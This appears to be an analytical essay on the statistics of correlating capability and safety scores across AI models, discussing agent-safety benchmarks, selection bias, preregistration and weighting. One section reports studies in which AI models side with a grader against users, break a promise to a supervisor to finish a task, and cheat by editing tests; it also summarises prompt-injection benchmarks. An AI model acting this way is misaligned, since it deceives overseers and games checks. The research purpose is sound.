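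Splitting the items also can't be used to measure how much a score would change if the same model took the test again. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per test, through APIs whose routing they couldn't fully control, so they didn't measure this source of error.

### How the tests selected the models

The 18 models with scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm are the ones that could complete all three tests. AgentHarm requires native tool use, the ability to call tools through the model's API in a fixed format. Qwen-2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1 and Cohere's Command-R have no usable AgentHarm score. The researchers couldn't tell from the saved records whether Command-R or the service that routed the requests had failed, so they left its score missing instead of counting it as a failure.

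For R-Judge, a model had to give a readable verdict on at least 90% of the logs. Qwen3-32B failed because 21% of its output was unreadable. Among the newer candidates, GPT-5 gave valid verdicts on only 20.1% of the logs, and the run with Gemini-2.5-Pro stopped after 228 of 571. The rule can therefore remove some of the strongest models because of their output format, while AgentHarm's requirement removes small models that handle tools badly. Together, the two requirements can narrow the panel's range of capability from both ends.

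*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) leaves out invalid answers because nobody can tell whether an attack succeeded when the agent produced nothing usable. Its main table includes only agents with more than 50% valid answers. Wang and colleagues kept every model but used the same kind of score, the share of attacks that fail among valid answers.

The share of valid answers ranged from 38.7% for Llama-3.1-8B to 100% for o3-mini. It correlated at +0.55 with capability across 21 models, so weaker models tended to lose more of their answers. Wang and colleagues therefore published two extreme alternative scores, one that counts every invalid answer as safe and one that counts it as a successful attack. The last column below uses those scores and the GPQA results in their table of 18 models.

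| Invalid answers | Llama-3.1-8B robustness | o3-mini robustness | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 31.9% | 87.3% | 0.30 |
| Counted as safe | 73.7% | 87.3% | 0.23 |
| Counted as successful attacks | 12.3% | 87.3% | 0.56 |

With 18 models, a correlation must exceed 0.47 to be significant. A researcher could therefore use the same models and answers to report either a significant link between capability and resistance to attacks or no detectable link, depending on how invalid answers are scored. Counting them all as resistance or all as completed attacks is unrealistic, because an agent that produces gibberish has neither resisted an attack nor carried one out. But excluding them assumes that they would have split in the same proportions as the valid answers, and for Llama-3.1-8B that assumption covers 184 of 300 items.

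InjecAgent's adjusted correlations with the outside criteria changed less across the three rules. Its correlation with jailbreak safety, for example, was between 0.18 and 0.21, and its correlation with success at the retail tasks was between 0.09 and 0.30. The audit's conclusions about those criteria were the same under all three rules.

### AgentHarm and jailbreak safety

The audit's largest capability-adjusted correlation is +0.72, between AgentHarm safety and safety under jailbreaks across 19 models. Resampling developers gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The researchers first measured jailbreak safety with a single template, under which 11 of 22 models refused everything, and found a correlation of +0.50. Averaging over three templates left no model with a perfect score and raised the correlation.

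One would expect the two tests to agree closely, because they cover many of the same kinds of harm. The forbidden requests come from a set in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) that covers six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. All six have close counterparts among AgentHarm's eleven categories, which include fraud, drugs, harassment and disinformation.

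The scoring is similar too. Souly and colleagues' formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A model scores high on harm only if it is both willing and able to help, and the same is true of AgentHarm. A weak model can look safe on both tests for the same reason, and the capability score may not remove this effect because it measures knowledge and not the ability to finish a task.

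Wang and colleagues accept the overlap and call the result convergent evidence about compliance with harmful requests. They don't present it as evidence of general safety, and AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with misalignment safety (+0.13) offers little support for that claim. They also checked other explanations. Both tests used graders from OpenAI, which could have produced the correlation, but it was +0.67 when they replaced AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini. AgentHarm safety also had almost no correlation with refusing harmless requests (−0.01 over 17 models), which is evidence against the test simply rewarding models that refuse everything.

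Missing models are a more serious problem. Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B have every score this analysis needs except AgentHarm's. To see how much they could matter, Wang and colleagues recomputed the correlation for every combination of safety scores the two models could have, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Across all 10,201 combinations, it stayed between +0.46 and +0.78.

This check is strong because it requires no assumption about why the scores are missing. It works because only two models have missing scores and the scores have fixed limits. With ten such models, the range would probably have been too wide to be useful.

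The +0.72 correlation is well supported for models that can complete the test, but the evidence that the correlation is positive among models in general is weaker. The correlation is lowest if both missing models have safety scores of 0.90 or more. With both at 0.90, the interval from resampling developers runs from −0.22 to +0.90. Scores that high are plausible for models that handle tools badly, since the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89.

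### Twelve newer models on four tests

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) also found little agreement between safety tests in an earlier check of twelve models, none of which was in Wang and colleagues' original panel. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared the models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a performance target by breaking ethical or legal rules.

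Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W. It adds up each model's ranks across the tests and asks how much the totals differ. If m tests rank n models without ties, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the totals from their mean, then

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

W is 1 when all tests give the same order. It averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. Li and colleagues found W = 0.10 (p = 0.94) and concluded that the tests agree no more than random rankings would.

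The comparison contains less information than its four tests and 12 models suggest. On InjecAgent, 10 of the 11 models in the calculation tied at zero successful attacks, and one attack in 50 succeeded against Grok 4.20, so the InjecAgent ranking depended entirely on a single attack. Llama 4 Maverick, the only model with a substantial attack rate (42%), was left out of the calculation because API limits had kept it from finishing AgentHarm.

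W also depends on how ties on this scale are handled. With average ranks for tied models and the standard correction, the published scores give a W of about 0.19, which is still below the average for random rankings.

The AgentDojo scores are more doubtful. Li and colleagues calculate the share of successful attacks as one minus "security", and by this measure every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in Debenedetti and colleagues' original design, the security function checks whether the attacker's goal has been met, so one minus its value would be the share of attacks that failed. If the software Li and colleagues used follows that design, their AgentDojo ranking is reversed.

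The same three models resisted all 50 attacks in InjecAgent, which also tests injected instructions, so it is plausible that the AgentDojo column is reversed. Li and colleagues defend the scores by showing that AgentDojo's different settings rank the models similarly, but the settings would agree just as well if all their scores were reversed. Reversing the column raises W from 0.19 to about 0.56, which would be moderate agreement. The released scripts and result summaries should make it easy to check whether the column is reversed. Until somebody does, the W of 0.10 is weak support for the claim that safety tests disagree.

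Other comparisons in the same data don't depend on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.06 on AgentHarm, where lower is safer. On ODCV-Bench, Claude broke the rules in 12% of runs (interval 6% to 20%) and Gemini in 45% (interval 35% to 56%). The AgentHarm scores alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either model.

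## Designs and analyses that reduce or expose the problem

Researchers can limit the effects of chance by planning ahead and testing more models. Selection is harder to correct for, because doing so takes information about models that aren't in the panel. Training models specially for a study helps with both problems, but such models vary much less than the ones on the market.

### Fixing the plan before scoring

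Anyone who correlates two metrics has to choose which models to include, which score to take from each test, how to treat invalid output and when to stop adding models. Each choice adds a way for a correlation to arise by chance. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the choice of R-Judge score alone could turn a weak correlation with MMLU into a strong one. When no relation exists, researchers who check for significance after testing a third, two-thirds and all of their planned models, and stop as soon as they find it, will report one about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

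The usual safeguard is preregistration, which means publishing a time-stamped plan before collecting any data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that this works poorly with language models, because a researcher can privately run the study on models that are already available, adjust it until it gives the desired result and then register the final version. They propose that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

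One study tested whether false effects persist from one model to the next when models label data for research. It used 11 combinations of prompts and settings in two tasks with known answers. In one task, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, which should contain none. In the other, models compared what people ate on two consecutive days, and the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time. When a setting produced a false effect with one model, the effect did not appear with the next model in 73.9% of cases in the first task and 72.7% in the second. In a preregistered trial, seven settings produced a false effect with the older model, and six of those effects did not appear with the next eligible model, Grok 4.20.

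The 72.7% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted an effect once a model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, and a model answering at random would do that about 31% of the time. Most effects of that kind would vanish with the next model, however the researcher had produced them. The protocol still works in such cases, since its purpose is to catch results that don't repeat.

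Each new release adds only one data point to a correlation across models. A study that needs 29 new models might wait a long time, and it would then describe a later generation. It is more practical to register the analysis for an existing list of models before scoring any of them, and to keep later releases for a separate test. Thomas and colleagues' template suits either approach. Researchers using it specify eligibility rules that an outsider could apply to any new release, define valid output, and set the rate of invalid output above which they will drop a model. Such a plan stops researchers from choosing among results, but it doesn't add models or make the list more representative.

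### Whether enough models exist

The plan should also state the minimum detectable correlation, so that readers know what a null result could mean. The table gives the number of models needed for 80% power. The third column assumes four models per developer and an ICC of 0.5 for both metrics. These assumptions raise the required number of models by a factor of 1.75.

| True correlation | Unrelated models needed | Models needed with four per developer | Developers needed |
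|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 51 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 149 | 38 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 340 | 85 |

Wang and colleagues' largest panel had 41 models from 12 organisations, and Desai and colleagues had 53 models from 31 families. Researchers studying current models can therefore hope to detect a correlation of 0.5. Detecting 0.3 would take an unusually broad panel, and 0.2 is too small to detect in any study limited to frontier models. Open leaderboards list thousands of models, but many are fine-tuned from the same few base models.

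Counting developers or families also gives only a rough count of independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Their errors on individual questions correlated at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Errors that all models share shift every score together, so they have little effect on a correlation across models. Yang and Chen found clearer similarity within families on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They estimated how closely two models' scores would move together if the questions changed, and got a typical correlation of 0.71 within families and 0.50 between providers.

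### Pooling noisy estimates

If no single panel is large enough, researchers can combine several. A hierarchical model assumes that the true correlations in different panels are similar but not identical, and it pulls each estimate towards the common average. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes this "partial pooling" as a middle way between treating all groups as the same and treating each one separately. Noisy estimates move the most. On Fisher's scale, the weight that a panel of n unrelated models keeps on its own estimate is

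w = τ² / [τ² + 1/(n − 3)]

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values across panels. The average gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. Suppose that τ is 0.2, the average correlation is 0.30 and one panel of ten models finds 0.70. Its weight is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.143) = 0.22, and the pooled estimate for that panel is 0.41. If the panel had 50 models, its weight would be 0.65 and the pooled estimate 0.59.

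Pooling needs roughly comparable panels that share few models. With only a few panels, the data provide little information about τ, so the result depends on what the researcher assumes about it beforehand. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, that choosing this assumption gives the analyst some freedom. Pooling also doesn't correct for selection. If every panel excludes the same kind of model, the pooled estimate will be more precise but just as biased.

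Most hierarchical models used in AI evaluation pool data across questions and subject areas. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three other methods and found them the most stable on a test of AI agents. When the amount of data varied, their estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much as estimates from resampling whole clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian intervals for small tests, because the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in simulations with 100 questions. These methods improve the scores that go into a correlation, but they don't increase the number of AI models.

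More runs of the same models can't make up for too few models either. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) derives this limit for pooled guesses from several language models, and it holds for an average score too. With M models and K runs of each, the variance of the average is

(variance between models) / M + (variance between runs) / (M × K)

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across models and 5 points across runs of the same model, the mean score of ten models with one run each has a standard error of 3.5 points. A hundred runs per model would lower it only to 3.2, while 40 models with one run each would lower it to 1.8.

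A hierarchical model can also split each score into a part that the developer's models share and a part specific to the model, and estimate a separate correlation for each part, whereas an ordinary correlation mixes them. The correlation between developers shows whether companies with more capable models also have safer ones, while the correlation within developers shows whether a company's more capable models are its safer ones. *Computational Typology* (2025) did this for two grammatical features of human languages. The features were clearly related across language families, but the estimate within families was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. With a panel of eight developers, the correlation between developers would also be imprecise, because it would come from only eight data points.

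### Drawing models from a list

The most direct remedy for selection is to list every eligible model and draw the panel at random. Researchers first have to define which models are eligible, for example all those publicly available for download or through an API on a certain date. They can then divide the list by capability or developer and draw from each part, which follows BenchBench's advice to cover the full range.

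The Open LLM Leaderboard shows how much random sampling can help. The correlation between MATH and MuSR is about 0.50 across the full list, but it was negative among the 188 curated models in *BenchScope*. If 50 models were drawn at random from the full list, the correlation would fall between about 0.26 and 0.68 in 95% of draws. This range holds even though many of the listed models are related, because the draw itself is random.

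A sample of models can become biased when researchers select the models and again when some drop out. *BayesAME* (2026) reports dividing the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard into five bands of accuracy, which gave a wide range of capability. But the researchers then took the most popular models in each band, and popular models may differ from others in exactly the properties under study. Missing data also reduced the 300 models they picked to between 102 and 288, depending on the benchmark. A random draw stays random only if researchers test nearly every model they drew, or at least report which ones failed and fill in extreme scores for them, as Wang and colleagues did.

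### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

Researchers who already have a panel can sometimes correct it with inverse-probability weighting, which weights each case in proportion to one divided by its chance of inclusion. In an example from *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, a person who had a 20% chance of entering a study gets a weight of five, representing that person and four similar people who didn't enter. Horvitz and Thompson proposed the method in survey research, according to *Attention‐deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms and brain morphology*.

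In a variant of the earlier example, the company trains 100 versions of a model, with capability and safety unrelated. It releases a fifth of the versions that are neither capable nor safe, instead of scrapping them all.

| Versions | Trained | Chance of release | Released | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and safe | 25 | 100% | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Capable only | 25 | 100% | 25 | 1 | 25 |
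| Safe only | 25 | 100% | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Neither | 25 | 20% | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Capability and safety correlate at −0.33 among the 80 released versions. Weighting brings the correlation to zero, which is its value among all 100 versions. But weighting can't correct for the absence of a kind of model that companies never release. If the company had scrapped all 25 versions that were neither capable nor safe, the correlation would be −0.5 with or without weighting.

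The correction also reduces precision, and *Integration of former child and adolescent study participants* includes a warning about this for users of such weights. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 100² / 200 = 50, so the 80 weighted versions provide about as much information as 50 unweighted ones.

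A model's real chance of inclusion is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it from a fuller list of models. For the 188 models in *BenchScope*, they could use the leaderboard's other models and predict inclusion from size, date, developer and capability. But at most 27 of the 188 have fewer than 14 billion parameters, and these would get very large weights because they would have to represent all the small models on the leaderboard.

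*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) sets out two assumptions behind weighting. Every case in the target population must have had some chance of inclusion, and the estimates of those chances must account for every trait that affects both inclusion and the relation under study. Nobody can check either assumption from the observed cases alone. Using estimated chances may also leave the correction incomplete. *Non-random sampling leads to biased estimates of transcriptome association* reports that, in simulations of genetic data, weighting reduced the average bias from 73.6% to 24.4% with the true chances, but only to 44.5% with estimated ones.

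The choice of list used to build the weights matters even more. Rayner, Hannigan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and adjusting for selection biases*, used register data on 296,987 Norwegian mothers, 29% of whom had joined a health study. Weights built by predicting who joined removed 75% of the bias that joining had caused in associations between traits. Weights built from the participants alone, by predicting who was still in the study eight years later, removed only 14% of that bias. Similarly, a researcher with a leaderboard's full list can correct for which listed models got a safety score, but not for which models companies released and submitted.

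### Asking how strong selection would have to be

Without data on the missing models, researchers can turn the question around and ask what selection would have to look like to explain their result. Suppose that both metrics affect entry equally, and let x be the share of each metric's variance that selection removes. The selection formula then becomes

r′ = (r − x) / (1 − x), so x = (r − r′) / (1 − r′)

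where r is the true correlation and r′ the observed one. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and misalignment safety in their original 21 models. To produce this from a true correlation of zero, selection would need x = 0.44 / 1.44 = 0.31. If half of all candidate models entered the panel, capability and safety would have to account for 96% of the variance in the selection score. If a tenth entered, they would have to account for 74%. Price, timing and API access surely matter more than that leaves room for, so selection alone is an unlikely explanation. Chance is a better one, since the interval for that correlation already includes zero.

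Griffith and colleagues did a similar search for early reports that smokers were less likely to catch COVID-19. They assumed that smoking had no effect and tried many combinations of influences on who was included in the data. In 40% of these, selection alone at least doubled or halved the apparent odds of infection. That figure depends on which combinations they tried, so it isn't the probability that the reports were wrong.

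An easy check for selection bias is to compare results from samples with different entry rules. Among users of a symptom-tracking app, those who took certain blood-pressure drugs were about twice as likely to report COVID-19 symptoms. The odds ratio had been above four in an earlier, smaller sample, and the drugs looked mildly protective among users who had taken a COVID-19 test. For AI models, a researcher could compare open models, API models and the models on a particular leaderboard. Large differences would be a warning of selection bias, but agreement would be weaker evidence against it, because all these groups leave out unreleased models.

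### Training models for the comparison

Researchers can make models that differ in safety, instead of looking for them, by training copies of one base model that differ in a single property and testing every copy. Release decisions and leaderboards then don't affect which copies they see, and differences between companies can't explain the results. Comparing checkpoints of one training run has similar advantages.

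Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, they had access to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that outsiders can't get. The run used reinforcement learning without any safety training. In reinforcement learning, a grader (here an automatic one) scores a model's outputs, and training reinforces those that score well. The researchers wanted to know whether such training makes a model more likely to side with the grader when the grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers.

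The grader usually rewards what users want, so ordinary behaviour can't show which of the two a model follows. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the first copy uses the style more than the second, the model follows the grader. The comparisons covered three features of coding style and all six pairings of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. That took 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in all.

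On average across 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early checkpoint did against each of the other three authorities. Pairings without the grader changed much less, which is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints absorb any document better. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

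Another test examined honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, documents described a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

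Each percentage is based on about 300 attempts, so the difference grew by far too much, from 16 to 78 points, for the change to be noise in the test. A correlation across four released models could not provide such strong evidence.

However, the evidence is strong only for this run. The four checkpoints are successive states of one model, so for the claim that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking in general, the sample size is one. The 144 fine-tuned copies don't increase that number, and a single run can't show how much runs differ. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Later checkpoints are also more capable and reason at greater length, which could explain the increase, but the researchers examined several such explanations and found none that accounted for it.

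Their comparison of "reward hackers" adds some variety by including models from two developers. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained the models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The shift grew in both models, but by such different amounts that neither figure is a good basis for predicting what would happen in a third.

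Fine-tuned copies of a model are also very similar to one another. Yang and Chen trained six groups of variants from open models. Within the groups made by ordinary fine-tuning, two variants' right and wrong answers typically correlated at 0.73 to 0.90. In a group trained on preferences between answers, the correlation was 0.96. A correlation computed across such variants covers a narrow range of capability and may not hold for a different base model.

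The best compromise is to repeat the same treatment on base models from several developers and compare each treated model with its own original. If safety training lowered capability in all eight unrelated base models tested, the probability of all eight changing in the same direction by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. This design needs far fewer models than a correlation does, because each model serves as its own comparison. However, it shows only what a particular kind of training does, while a buyer may want to know how the models on sale differ for whatever reason.

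### One claim taken through the checks

Suppose researchers report that, across 24 leaderboard models, safer models are less capable (r = −0.35). The panel has four models from each of six developers, and both metrics have an ICC of 0.5. The researchers had no registered plan and tried three safety scores before reporting the strongest correlation. The leaderboard lists models according to their average score across capability and safety tests.

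For 24 unrelated models, a correlation of −0.35 has a 95% interval from −0.66 to 0.06 and p = 0.094. If there were no true relation and the three safety scores were independent, the probability that at least one would give a result this strong by chance is 1 − (1 − 0.094)³ = 0.26. With 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the smallest correlation that 24 models can detect is 0.55, and detecting a true correlation of −0.35 would take 62 unrelated models.

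**Related models.** Dividing the sample size of 24 by the factor of 1.75 used above gives an effective sample size of 13.7, which widens the interval to [−0.75, 0.23].

The leaderboard also publishes the capability scores of the models it rejected. The spread of capability in the panel is 0.8 times the spread among all submitted models. The usual correction for range restriction would strengthen the correlation to −0.42, but it assumes that selection depended only on capability, and here selection also depended on safety.

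The next table gives the correlation among all candidates that would produce a correlation of −0.35 in the panel, depending on how much the two metrics influenced which models were selected.

| Share of the selection score due to the two metrics | If half of the candidates got in | If a tenth got in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 20% | −0.29 | −0.27 |
| 50% | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| 100% | +0.14 | +0.48 |

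If the leaderboard listed exactly the better half of submitted models by the average of the two scores, the correlation among all submitted models would be +0.14. Under the same assumption, the formula gives a capability spread of 0.80, which matches the panel. Repeating the calculation with the ends of the wider interval gives a range of −0.43 to +0.63 for the correlation among submitted models. The leaderboard's operators could replace this estimate with a direct one by releasing the safety scores of the models they rejected.

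The original sentence could also suggest that making a model safer costs capability. No correlation across these 24 models can establish that, and a test would need models trained with and without the safety measure. The data support a more modest report:

> Among 24 listed models from six developers, the safer ones tended to be less capable, but this could be due to chance (r = −0.35, 95% interval −0.75 to 0.23, allowing for similarity among models from the same developer). We tried three safety scores and report the strongest result. The leaderboard selects models by a combined capability and safety score, which can produce a negative correlation by itself. Among all submitted models, the correlation could be negative, absent or positive.
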